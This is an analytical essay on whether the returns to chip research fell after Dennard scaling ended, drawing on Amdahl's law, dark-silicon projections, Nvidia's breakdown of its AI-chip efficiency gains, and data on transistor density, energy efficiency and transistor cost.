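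The performance data are also less reliable after 2007. The fastest results since then come from software that automatically spreads a program over several cores, so they overstate the speed of one core. *A look back at single threaded cpu performance* (Preshing on Programming, 2012) cites Bill Dally of Nvidia, who had predicted growth of 19% a year for single-threaded programs, which run on one core, and later put the actual figure closer to 5%. If Dally was right, growth slowed much more after 2004 than the textbook's 23% suggests.

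### Why more cores did not replace faster ones

Doubling the speed of a processor halves the time that every program takes, provided memory keeps up. Doubling the number of cores speeds up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time. Amdahl's law gives the size of the benefit. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel, N cores speed up the whole program by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

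A program might run for 100 seconds on one core, of which 10 seconds are serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before. On two cores, the parallel 90 seconds take 45, so the program finishes in 55. On 64 cores, they take 1.4 seconds, but the serial part still takes 10, so the program finishes in 11.4.

| Cores | Running time (seconds) | Speed-up | Speed-up from one core N times as fast |
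|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 55 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 8 | 21.3 | 4.7 | 8 |
| 32 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 32 |
| 64 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 64 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 10 | – |

If 10% of a program's work can't be run in parallel, going from 32 cores to 64 makes the program only 12% faster. No number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast as on one core.

Power use makes the problem worse. Hennessy (2020) notes in a slide presentation that a chip's energy use rises roughly in line with the number of active cores, so performance must rise as fast to keep energy efficiency steady. In the example, running all 64 cores throughout would use 64 times the power for 8.8 times the speed, or about seven times the energy per run. Switching off idle cores during the serial part would save most of that energy but would not shorten the run.

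These limits help explain how the end of Dennard scaling could have lowered r even while research kept doubling transistor counts. For many programs, each doubling was worth less than the one before.

### The dark-silicon projections

Dark silicon is the part of a chip that must stay switched off because the chip cannot run all its transistors at once. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) estimated how much this would limit the performance of multicore chips. They asked whether processors in 2024 would be 32 times as fast as those of 2008, as they would be if performance doubled in each of five generations.

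They combined three models. The first projected how the speed, size and power of transistors would change between the 45-nanometre and 8-nanometre nodes, using either an optimistic industry roadmap or a more conservative forecast. The second used data on 152 real processors to find the best performance a single core could reach for a given area and power. The third calculated how fast 12 programs, each between 75% and 99.99% parallel, would run on chips with different numbers and arrangements of cores. The team held the cores' area and power at the levels of a four-core Intel chip from 2008, with a limit of 125 watts, and searched for the best design at each node.

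The best design was on average 7.9 times as fast as the 2008 chip under the optimistic roadmap, but only 3.5 times as fast under the conservative forecast. Chips built from many simple cores, like those in GPUs, did worse on these programs, at 2.7 and 2.4 times respectively. Under the optimistic roadmap, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres.

The study's "nearly 24-fold gap" is the difference between 32 and 7.9. As a ratio, performance falls short by a factor of four. Doublings are a more useful comparison for r. A speed-up of 7.9 is about three doublings instead of five, so if each generation took the same amount of research as before, r would fall by 40%. Davidson's r for FLOP per dollar also fell by 40%, from 7.1 to 4.3. The match is partly a coincidence, because the study measured the speed of particular programs at fixed power and did not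 account for price.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested power and parallelism separately. When power was the only limit and they assumed programs were 99% parallel, most programs still sped up only about 15-fold. When they raised the power budget to 500 watts and left the programs as they were, eight of the 12 sped up no more than tenfold. Removing either limit alone would therefore not have restored the old rate of progress.

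The projections tended to be optimistic. The model left out delays when cores wait for one another or compete for memory. Under the industry roadmap, a 3-gigahertz processor of 2008 would run at almost 12 gigahertz by the 8-nanometre node, but the fastest clock in the textbook's chart, which extends to about 2022, is 5.1 gigahertz. However, the results apply only to general-purpose programs on chips with a fixed power budget. When the team modelled ray tracing, a method of drawing realistic images, the best 8-nanometre design had 4,864 cores and only 8% dark silicon.

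### How much of the slowdown came from lower returns

In the *Takeoff speeds report*'s data, growth in FLOP per dollar fell from 61% a year before 2008 to 23% a year afterwards. If r had stayed at 7.1, slower growth in research input would have reduced it only to 38% a year. Slower input growth therefore accounts for 23 of the 38 percentage points of the drop, or about 60%, and the fall in r from 7.1 to 4.3 accounts for the other 15, or about 40%.

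The split between the two causes depends on which change is calculated first, because growth in FLOP per dollar is the product of r and input growth. If r falls first, while input still grows 8.5% a year, FLOP per dollar grows 37% a year. The fall in r then accounts for about 65% of the slowdown, and slower input growth for 35%. Neither order is more correct, so the two causes were probably of similar size.

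The split is also sensitive to the 2008 value for FLOP per dollar. Taking the change in input first, as before, lower returns account for about a quarter of the slowdown if the true value was half of what Davidson used, and about half of the slowdown if it was double.

The calculation does not show why research spending slowed, and lower returns may have been one cause. Soft Machines argues that companies will stop investing once better chips no longer repay the cost of the research. It estimates that the next doubling of processor performance would cost more than $100 billion, at a time when Intel was spending $12 billion a year on research. Four companies were still developing 10-nanometre manufacturing, and one, GlobalFoundries, dropped out before the next node. If poor returns did discourage investment, the end of Dennard scaling was responsible for more than 40% of the slowdown.

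The timing only partly supports this. In the data Soft Machines plots, research spending levelled off around 2000, several years before performance growth slowed, so lower returns after 2005 cannot have caused spending to level off. Spending rose again from 2010, yet growth in single-processor performance continued to slow. Lower returns would explain that slowdown, although research takes years to reach products.

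### A sudden break or a gradual decline

Even if r fell, the fall may not have happened in 2005. Davidson's values are averages over 38 years and 10 years, and a gradual decline could produce the same averages as a sudden drop. For example, if r had fallen in a straight line from about 9.3 in 1970 to about 3.7 in 2018, it would have averaged 7.1 before 2008 and 4.3 afterwards, as in his table.

The difference matters for forecasts. If the end of Dennard scaling caused a single drop, r could have been stable since, and its recent average would be a reasonable guide to the future. If r has been declining steadily, extending the same straight line gives a value of about 2.8 by 2026. The rapid progress of AI chips since 2023 is evidence against a decline that steep, at least for those chips.

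Other evidence also suggests a more gradual change than a break. Supply voltages had been falling more slowly than Dennard's rule required for years before 2005. In the Soft Machines data, the research needed per doubling rises at a fairly steady rate. The textbook's growth rates fall in three steps, and the textbook attributes the later ones to the limits of parallel work and the slowing of Moore's law. The end of Dennard scaling can explain why performance growth fell from 52% to 23%, and it made the limits of parallel work matter more, but it did not slow the growth in transistor counts.

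Zhang proposes replacing exponential growth with a smooth curve that slows over time. In this curve, the logarithm of transistor density rises in proportion to t/ln(t), where t is the number of years since 1943. The curve slows too little to explain the processor record. Its growth rate falls by only about 10% between 1985 and 2020, while the growth rate of single-processor performance fell by about 80% between 1986–2003 and the period since 2015. For single-core performance, Zhang suggests a curve that flattens faster, in which the logarithm of performance follows the logarithm of time. If this curve also starts in 1943, its growth rate still falls by less than half between 1985 and 2020. A smooth decline remains possible, but it would have to be much steeper around 2005 than the decline in either curve.

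### Work that runs in parallel

A defender of constant returns can also object that single-processor speed is the wrong measure. Chipmakers largely stopped trying to maximise it after 2004, when Intel cancelled its single-processor projects and switched to multicore chips. A benchmark that runs one program at a time misses most of what multicore research achieved, especially in data centres, where thousands of separate tasks run at once.

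The objection is strongest for AI. Neural networks mostly need matrix arithmetic, and Zhang notes that basic vector and matrix operations can in theory speed up in proportion to the number of processors. Amdahl's law limits speedup much less when very little of the work is serial. With 64 cores, a program runs 60 times as fast if 0.1% of the work is serial, compared with 8.8 times as fast if 10% is serial. The ray-tracing result in the dark-silicon study is consistent with this.

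This weakens the case for a fall in r but does not remove it. FLOP per dollar already includes parallel arithmetic, and on that measure Davidson's r still fell by 40%, or by 27% if his GPU figure of 5.2 is the better guide to recent years. The two-thirds fall for single processors is a reasonable estimate for software that has to run mostly in sequence, but it is too pessimistic for the chips that train and run AI systems.

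### General-purpose processors up to 2026

General-purpose processors have kept improving, but slowly. The latest edition of the textbook, published in November 2025, puts growth since 2015 at 9% a year, using data up to about 2022. The fastest clock in its chart is only about 60% faster than that of a 3.2-gigahertz Intel chip from around 2003.

In the previous edition, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), the same chart showed performance growing only 3.5% a year after 2015, a rate at which it takes 20 years to double. That estimate covered only a few years, and later processors did better. With cumulative input growing at 5.4% a year, the older figure implies an r of about 0.6 for single processors and the newer one implies 1.6, which puts them on opposite sides of the self-acceleration threshold of 1. An estimate of r from a few years of data can therefore be wrong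 about whether r exceeds 1, which is the question that matters most in takeoff models.

Transistor counts have also fallen behind Moore's law. In 2010, Intel's newest microprocessor had 1.17 billion transistors. Hennessy and colleagues calculate that a comparable chip in 2022 should have had about 106 billion, but Apple's M2 had 20 billion. The size of the shortfall depends on which chip represents each year, since manufacturers sell chips of very different sizes. If transistor counts are growing more slowly, general-purpose processors are losing the main benefit that shrinking transistors still offered after 2005.

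Hennessy and colleagues conclude that only specialisation can still greatly improve performance, energy use and cost together. They expect future processors to include several cores that each do one kind of computation very well. They also report that the release of ChatGPT greatly sped up the adoption of chips designed only for AI.

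## The case that progress moved into chip design

Hennessy and colleagues believe that only specialisation can still improve chips greatly. If they are right, the speed of general-purpose processors is a poor guide to the returns on research since 2005. Researchers may have found a new source of progress in chip design, and r may have held steady for the arithmetic AI systems do while falling for ordinary software.

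In *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, Kressel takes up Bloom and colleagues' question of whether ideas are getting harder to find. Kressel accepts that transistor density will take about ten years to double instead of two, but argues that engineers now make progress on three-dimensional chip structures, packaging that brings memory and logic closer together, and other bottlenecks that transistor counts do not measure.

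Before Dennard scaling ended, chipmakers had little reason to specialise. A specialised chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and the next generation of general-purpose chips could quickly overtake it (Hooker, 2020, *The Hardware Lottery*). At the textbook's earlier growth rate of 52% a year, a general-purpose processor became 3.5 times as fast in three years, so a specialised chip designed to be three times as fast as its general-purpose rival would have lost that advantage by the time it went on sale. At the later rate of 9% a year, the rival gains only 30% over the same period.

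Neural networks benefited from GPUs almost by accident, because GPUs already existed for video games. Hooker notes that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and that a project a year later did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

### How AI chips save energy and transistors

Power limits the speed of a modern chip, so a design that uses less energy per operation can do more operations per second. Most of the energy savings in AI chips come from cutting work other than arithmetic.

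A general-purpose processor has to fetch each instruction, decode it and find the numbers it refers to. It also guesses which instructions will come next and discards the work when it guesses wrong. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, puts the energy of one instruction on such a processor at 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Adding two 16-bit integers accounts for only 0.032 of those picojoules. GPU designers leave out the guessing and fill the chip with simple arithmetic units, which works well when a program contains thousands of independent calculations. The overhead falls to about 30 picojoules per instruction.

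That is still 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed to multiply two 16-bit numbers and add the result to a third. Nvidia therefore introduced instructions that each do more arithmetic. Dally (2026) describes the steps in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture at the National University of Singapore. The table combines the lecture's operation counts with the energy figures from the 2023 talk. The last two columns are calculated from these numbers.

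| Instruction (16-bit numbers) | Arithmetic operations | Energy for arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead as share of total | Total energy per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 95% | 15.8 |
| Four of each at once | 8 | 6 | 30 | 83% | 4.5 |
| Multiplication of two 4×4 matrices | 128 | 110 | 30 | 21% | 1.1 |

The matrix instruction, which Nvidia markets as a tensor core, arrived in 2017. It uses about a fourteenth as much energy per operation as the simplest instruction, with the same transistors and numerical precision.

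Lower precision saves energy in arithmetic. To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit integer multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one uses 0.2, a ratio of about 16. An 8-bit multiplier also needs fewer transistors, and the chip has fewer bits to store and move. Scientific computing needs 32 or 64 bits, but neural networks can work with much less precise numbers.

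Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so engineers have to choose those values carefully. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so it uses an average of 4.5 bits per number. Engineers also cut off rare extreme values so that the available values lie closer together where most of the data are. According to Dally, choosing the cut-off well makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

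Sparsity saves work by skipping multiplications by zero. Engineers can set many of a network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) to zero with little loss of accuracy, but zeros in irregular positions are hard for parallel hardware to exploit. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have supported a regular pattern in which two of every four weights are zero. This doubles the peak computing rate, but only for networks that engineers have adapted to the pattern.

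The remaining savings come from keeping data close to the arithmetic units. Reading a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip takes 640 picojoules, about as much as 170 floating-point multiplications. Reading it from a large memory on the same chip takes 50 picojoules, and reading it from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit takes 5. Matrix arithmetic benefits from nearby memory because it uses each number many times. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications but has only two million input numbers. If the chip reads each input from separate memory once and then keeps it nearby, those reads add only 1.3 picojoules per multiplication.

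### Nvidia's account of a thousandfold gain

In the 2023 talk, Dally estimated how much each of these changes contributed to a 1,000-fold increase in the peak speed at which a single Nvidia chip runs a trained network (inference). The increase was from the K20X of 2012 to the H100, about ten years later. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, which is about 5,000 times as fast as the K20X. The table also gives each factor in doublings, the unit in which r is measured.

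| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | Doublings | K20X to B200 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 4.0 | 32× | 5.0 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 3.6 | 12.5× | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 1.3 | 3× | 1.6 |
| Sparsity | 2× | 1.0 | 2× | 1.0 |
| Larger total chip area | – | – | 2× | 1.0 |
| Product | 1,000× | 10.0 | 4,800× | 12.2 |

Manufacturing supplied only 13% of the doublings in each period, although Nvidia moved from the 28-nanometre node to 5 and then 4 nanometres. Dally measured manufacturing's contribution by performance per watt. The spacing of the metal wires, which he considers a better guide than the node names, shrank slightly less than threefold, compared with the sevenfold shrink the names imply. Under Dennard's rules, a threefold shrink would have cut the energy of each switching event 27-fold. At constant voltage, it would have cut that energy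 only threefold, which is the gain Dally reports.

On these figures, manufacturing alone raised performance per watt by about 9% a year. Dividing by the 5.4% growth in Davidson's research input gives an r of about 1.7, close to the 1.6 for single processors since 2015. Dally says efficiency improved 1,250-fold in total over twelve years, which would give an r of about 11. Nearly all of the difference between these two values of r comes from chip design. Neither accounts for price, so they are not comparable with an r for FLOP per dollar.

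The breakdown is approximate. The first set of factors multiplies to exactly 1,000, so Dally probably calculated at least one of them by dividing the total gain by his estimates of the others. The starting point also makes the gain look larger, because Nvidia designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, and some of the later gain came from removing precision that neural networks never needed. Since speed rose 5,000-fold while efficiency rose 1,250-fold, the B200 must draw about four times as much power as the K20X.

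*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reaches a similar conclusion about manufacturing by a different method. It divides AI work into three kinds, according to whether arithmetic, memory bandwidth or delay limits its speed, and combines them with a version of Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

Each r is a share of the running time, unrelated to the returns parameter, and each s is the speed-up of that share. Moving a design from 12 to 3 nanometres speeds up arithmetic 14.5-fold but does not improve memory bandwidth. A language model that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% waiting for bandwidth and 10% on delays runs 2.9 times as fast overall, whereas Moore's law would suggest an eightfold gain over three generations. The gain from 7 to 3 nanometres is only 1.45-fold.

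### What a dollar buys

A faster chip raises FLOP per dollar only if its price rises more slowly than its speed. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 of 2025 delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016 at 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 36-fold, much less than performance per chip.

The longer records agree fairly well. In the GPU data for 2006–2022, which Davidson used to get an r of 5.2, performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) reports a rate that implies doubling every 2.6 years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026, updated in November) gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years since the early 2010s and says Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300, continues the pattern.

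Growth since 2023 has been faster, with a doubling time of 1.7 years in Epoch AI's sales data. A doubling time of 2.5 years means growth of 32% a year, just below the 36% lower bound of the confidence interval for the recent trend. Performance per dollar for buyers rose 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025, when Blackwell chips took over.

These rates are much slower than Nvidia's 5,000-fold gain implies, since doubling every 2.5 years gives only a 28-fold gain in twelve years. Most of the gap arises because Nvidia's chart treats a 4-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one and doesn't adjust for price. Dividing 5,000 by 32 for number formats and by 5.5 for price leaves about 28. The price comparison starts in 2016 instead of 2012, so the match is less exact than it looks, but it suggests that the gains in Nvidia's chart are broadly consistent with the gains to buyers.

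The best evidence that design still raises performance per dollar is the GB300's 2.3-fold advantage over the H100. Dally's factors imply that the better manufacturing process contributed only about a 1.2-fold improvement. A smaller number format alone could not explain the rest, because Epoch AI's measure accounts for the number of bits, so halving the bits while doubling the speed leaves it unchanged.

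Cheaper transistors cannot explain much of the gain either. *Defying Moore* estimates that a transistor at 7 nanometres costs 62% as much as one at 12 nanometres. The figure is 52% at 5 nanometres and still 50% at 3 nanometres.

Chips more specialised than GPUs appear to deliver even more performance per dollar. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as much as the H100, and Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much. Part of that advantage arises because Epoch AI prices these chips at what Amazon and Google pay to have them made, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit margin.

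### Gains that engineers can make only once

Smaller number formats and complex instructions together supplied about 70% of the doublings in Nvidia's longer comparison. Neither can continue for long.

Nvidia has halved its number format three times, from 32 bits to 4. Only two more halvings are possible, because a single bit can represent just two values. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed, so even a network that worked perfectly on 1-bit numbers would run only about four times as fast. Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further". The latest halving also brought a smaller gain. In Dally's breakdown, moving from 32 bits to 8 brought a factor of four per halving, while moving from 8 to 4 brought a factor of two.

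Better formats of the same size could still help. Dally favours storing the logarithm of each number, which would reduce the worst rounding error of a 4-bit number from 13% to 9% and turn multiplication into addition. The gain would be far smaller than the gain from dropping 28 bits.

Complex instructions are even closer to their limit. According to the 2026 lecture, overhead accounts for about 11% of the energy used by Nvidia's current chips. Eliminating it would let a chip do only about 12% more work for the same energy, compared with the 12.5-fold gain that Dally credits to these instructions so far.

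Speed per chip has nevertheless kept rising quickly. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* cites an earlier figure from Dally, a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020, or more than a doubling every year on average. From then until 2024 the gain was about 16-fold, or roughly a doubling every year. But the sources of the gain became less promising. Speed rose fivefold from the H100 to the B200. Manufacturing contributed a small part of that, and the rest came from halving the size of the number format again and joining two large pieces of silicon, or dies, into one product. In the lecture, Dally says Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" by adding the second die, which roughly doubles the work a product can do but also doubles the silicon it needs.

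In 2024, Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware about ten times as efficient again. At the rate of the previous twelve years, engineers would achieve all of that gain in about four years. An experimental Nvidia chip suggests that a gain of this size is possible. It performs 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100, and both use a 5-nanometre process. But it reaches that figure with 4-bit numbers and at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its voltage range, where transistors switch slowly. A product that ran this way would need much more silicon for the same speed, so its advantage per dollar would be smaller than its advantage per watt.

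### The accelerator wall

In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) tested whether design gains last by looking at fields that already used specialised chips. Their measure, the chip specialisation return, is the improvement in a chip's performance divided by the improvement expected from its transistors alone. If a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one and its transistors should have made it five times as fast, the specialisation return has doubled.

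A model built from the datasheets of 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 GPUs estimates the performance that transistors alone should provide. It predicts the number of transistors from a chip's area and process node, then uses the power limit to estimate how many can be active. For example, a large 5-nanometre chip would have about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45-nanometre one if power were unlimited, but only about 300 times at 800 watts.

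| Field | Total gain in performance | Gain from design |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chips | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video-decoding chips | up to 64× | none for the fastest chips |
| Graphics on GPUs, 65 to 16 nm | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× |
| Neural networks on reprogrammable chips | 9–24× | up to 6× |

Bitcoin mining is the clearest case. Miners repeat one fixed calculation, and they moved from ordinary processors to GPUs, then to reprogrammable chips, and finally to chips built only for mining. The best of these dedicated chips was about 600,000 times as fast for its area as an ordinary processor. Most of the gain from design came when miners switched to a new kind of chip, an effect Fuchs and Wentzlaff call a "non-recurring boost". Among the dedicated chips, better transistors supplied 8.3 of the 9 doublings in speed for a given area.

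Neural networks were the exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff thought this was because the field was young and researchers were still finding better algorithms, and they expected the design gains to level off as it matured. They took 5 nanometres to be the last node and extended the relationship between transistors and performance to that point. They projected that neural networks on reprogrammable chips would become only 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast as the best existing ones.

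Progress on GPUs was much greater. In Dally's chart, Nvidia's V100 of 2017 performed 125 trillion operations a second and the 5-nanometre H100 performed 4,000 trillion, a 32-fold increase. The projection concerned a different kind of chip, so this increase does not refute it, but it does show that a limit on one kind of chip need not limit the whole field. Extrapolating from past designs could not account for the later savings from 8-bit formats and sparsity.

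The study and Nvidia's breakdown also divide the credit between manufacturing and design differently. Fuchs and Wentzlaff credit manufacturing with everything that additional transistors make possible, including more arithmetic units and larger chips, while Dally credits it only with the improvement in performance per watt. By Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method, the B200's second die would count as a manufacturing gain, and the smaller number format would be the main design gain since the H100. That fits their prediction that design returns fall as a field matures, though a single generation is weak evidence.

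SIGARCH, the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, published a summary of the study. According to the summary, adding parallel units takes more transistors, so the dark-silicon problem that held back multicore processors eventually holds back accelerators too.

### New room in memory and packaging

Defenders of the design view can accept that each gain happens only once, because steady returns require only that researchers keep finding new ones. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, reports Dally's view that each new processor now needs fresh inventions, whereas engineers once relied on the physics of shrinking transistors.

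Memory is the most obvious place to look for further gains from chip design. A language model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and the chip has to read all of the model's active weights for each token. When the chip serves a single user, it uses each weight for only one multiplication before reading the next, so faster arithmetic makes little difference. It can use each weight it reads for many users at once, but each user then waits longer for an answer. Dally says Blackwell chips reach at most around 250 tokens per second for each user, and that Nvidia is aiming for 2,500 to 5,000.

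Memory bandwidth has improved, but less than arithmetic speed. The H100 reads 3.4 terabytes a second from memory and the B200 reads 8. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the venture-capital firm Wing, low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times as fast between the A100 of 2020 and Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, while memory bandwidth rose 11-fold. The gap leaves room for gains from memory research, but it also means that much of the recent increase in peak arithmetic speed does not benefit users who want quick answers.

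Measures that include memory show faster recent progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026) reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which AI systems work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, but their ratio implies that capacity for agentic inference per unit of arithmetic rose about 77%. The inference estimate accounts for memory and the links between chips, so improvements there are the likely cause.

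Packaging, the way manufacturers join dies and memory into one product, has made some of this possible. The two dies of a B200 exchange 10 terabytes a second, fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU, and Nvidia connects 72 such GPUs in a single cabinet. Google's chips are improving too. Epoch AI found that Google shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the total computing power. The average chip shipped was therefore about 20% more powerful, as Google moved to newer models.

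Some of the progress that now comes from memory and packaging raises costs, so performance per dollar grows more slowly than performance. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor, is the most expensive component of an AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), this memory and packaging limited the production of AI chips in 2025, not the supply of processor dies.

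Better design may also bring further gains with existing manufacturing technology. *Defying Moore* models a chip called Galileo that drops hardware AI does not need, such as circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, and sends data to each processing unit before the unit requests it. In the model, a 12-nanometre version outperforms both the 7-nanometre A100 and the 5-nanometre H100. Nobody has sold such a chip, and removing unneeded hardware is another one-time gain. But if the model is right, GPU designers could still have gained from more specialisation in 2022.

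How far gains from chip design can go depends on whether AI keeps using the same kind of arithmetic. Hooker describes capsule networks, an experimental design for computer vision that ran reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. Dally's more recent example is DeepSeek's V3 model, which relates the words in a text to one another in an unusual way. A chip built too narrowly for earlier models could not have run it well. Nvidia therefore gives up some efficiency to keep its GPUs programmable. A high r for AI chips reflects the returns on making today's neural networks cheaper to run, and much of that benefit could be lost if AI moved to a different approach.

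## How the answer depends on the measure of progress

A high r for AI chips describes one kind of output, the arithmetic that today's neural networks need. Measuring progress by transistor density, energy use, cost or price gives other values of r, which has risen since the mid-2000s by some of these measures and fallen by others.

With Davidson's figures for research input, r rises from 4.1 before 2008 to 6.5 afterwards if progress is measured by transistor counts, which Bloom and colleagues assume grow at a steady 35% a year. If progress is measured by FLOP per dollar instead, r falls from 7.1 to 4.3.

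Input growth fell by 36% between the two periods, from 8.5% to 5.4% a year, so r stays constant only if output growth falls by the same proportion. A measure of output whose growth slowed by less than 36% shows rising returns, and one whose growth slowed by more shows falling returns. Bloom and colleagues assume that output growth stayed at 35% a year, so r necessarily rises on their measure.

### Transistor density

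Burg and Ausubel, in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, use measurements instead of the assumption. They took the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel released each year from 1959 to 2013 and divided its transistor count by its area. In the later decades, transistors per chip grew 33% a year, doubling every 25 months, which is close to Bloom and colleagues' figure. But chip area also doubled every 8.3 years, so transistors per square millimetre grew only 25% a year, doubling every 33 months. About a quarter of the growth in transistor counts therefore came from larger chips, which cost more to make.

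At a steady 25% a year, r would still rise, from 3.0 before 2008 to 4.7 afterwards, but it would start much lower.

However, density grew in waves. Burg and Ausubel find that a series of S-curves fits the data better than an exponential. Density rose at least tenfold in about six years, then hardly at all for three or more, and the pattern repeated six times. A tenfold rise in six years is 38% a year, which would give an r of 7.1 at the later rate of input growth. A pause would give an r of zero. An estimate from less than a decade of data therefore depends heavily on where in a wave the data start and end.

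The last wave in their data, centred on 2008, took 9.5 years to go from 10% to 90% complete, compared with 4.9 years for the wave before it. Their fitted curve levels off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, though they expected one or two more waves to follow. At least one did, as Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or almost 100 million per square millimetre.

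Density has grown more slowly since 2012 than the historical 25% a year. According to Dally, the spacing of metal wires shrank just under threefold in twelve years, which implies that density rose a little less than ninefold, or about 18% a year. That growth rate gives an r of about 3.4, slightly above the earlier 3.0.

Returns look worse for the newest process nodes. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, began volume production at 5 nanometres in 2020 and at 2 nanometres in late 2025. By the company's figures, a typical chip became about 30% denser from 5 to 3 nanometres and 15% denser from 3 to 2. Together, these gains amount to only 7% a year, which gives an r of about 1.4.

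On-chip memory lowers the average. TSMC's smallest memory cell measured 0.021 square micrometres at 5 nanometres and was the same size in the main version of its 3-nanometre process. At 2 nanometres it shrank to about 0.0175, a 17% reduction in more than five years, whereas a single node once brought 50%. For memory cells alone, r would be about 0.6. The slowdown matters for AI chips because they save much of their energy by keeping data in memory beside the arithmetic units. Logic circuits have kept shrinking faster than memory, so the more memory a chip contains, the less it now benefits from a new node.

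### Energy per operation

The energy efficiency data come closest to supporting a constant r near five. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey measures efficiency as the number of computations a computer performs per kilowatt-hour at full load. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, he reports that this doubled every 1.6 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years afterwards. Its growth rate therefore fell by 38%, from 43% a year to 27%. Input growth fell by almost exactly the same proportion, so r changed little, from 5.1 in the earlier period to 4.9 in the later one.

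The slower rate is still faster than transistor physics alone would have allowed. If voltage had stayed fixed and a new node had arrived every two years, the energy per switching event would have fallen about 17% a year. Full Dennard scaling would have cut it by about 50% a year, continuously compounded. Small voltage reductions and better design made up part of the difference between these two rates.

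The close agreement between 5.1 and 4.9 is partly luck. Efficiency slowed in 2000, but the input figures do not change until 2008. If input was still growing 8.5% a year between those dates, r was only about 3. Research spending had levelled off around 2000, however, so r was probably higher. The earlier trend also starts long before the chip. According to Electronic Design, efficiency improved more than ten-billion-fold between the mid-1940s and 2000, which includes the gain from replacing vacuum tubes with transistors.

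The later figures rest partly on a forecast. In *Efficiency's brief reprieve* (2015), Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD used AMD's product plans to project that a doubling time of 2.7 years would continue through 2020. They expected faster gains in "typical-use efficiency", which also counts reductions in the power computers use when idle. Those reductions are valuable in a laptop but make little difference to an AI chip that runs at full load most of the time.

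### Whether transistors stopped getting cheaper

Smaller transistors do not have to be cheaper ones. Flamm (2019), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, breaks the cost down as follows:

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit of working silicon × silicon area per transistor

For decades, each new node halved the area of a transistor, while the processing cost per unit of silicon rose only slowly. Manufacturers held that cost down by occasionally moving to larger wafers, the discs of silicon on which they make chips. With a new node every three years, transistors became about 21% cheaper each year. When nodes began to arrive every two years in the mid-1990s, the annual decline approached 30%. But the last move to larger wafers came around 2002. The industry planned another for the 22-nanometre node but never made it, so processing costs kept rising.

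Accounts differ on whether costs then stopped falling. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips and pay others to make them, complained publicly that their costs were falling more slowly or not at all. Charts showing that transistors became more expensive below 28 nanometres circulated widely between 2012 and 2016, and Samsung's head of foundry marketing said the 14-nanometre node had raised the cost per transistor. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre generation for their graphics chips and waited five years to move on from 28 nanometres. For these buyers, r on this measure was close to zero for several years.

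Intel disputed this, but its own figures conflict with each other. In 2012 it showed investors a chart in which cost per transistor fell 34% a year between the 90- and 45-nanometre nodes, and 20% a year between the 45- and 22-nanometre nodes. A chart from 2015 put the declines over the same intervals at 18% and 15% a year. With Davidson's input growth, the 2012 chart implies that r fell from 4.0 to 3.7, and the 2015 chart that it rose from 2.2 to 2.7. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from the density of real chips to a theoretical figure that leaves out the extra space their wiring needs.

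The 2015 chart also projected that cost would fall further at 10 nanometres, with products in about 2017. Intel later postponed them to late 2019. If the saving was as large as projected but came two years late, cost fell 10% a year over that step instead of 16%.

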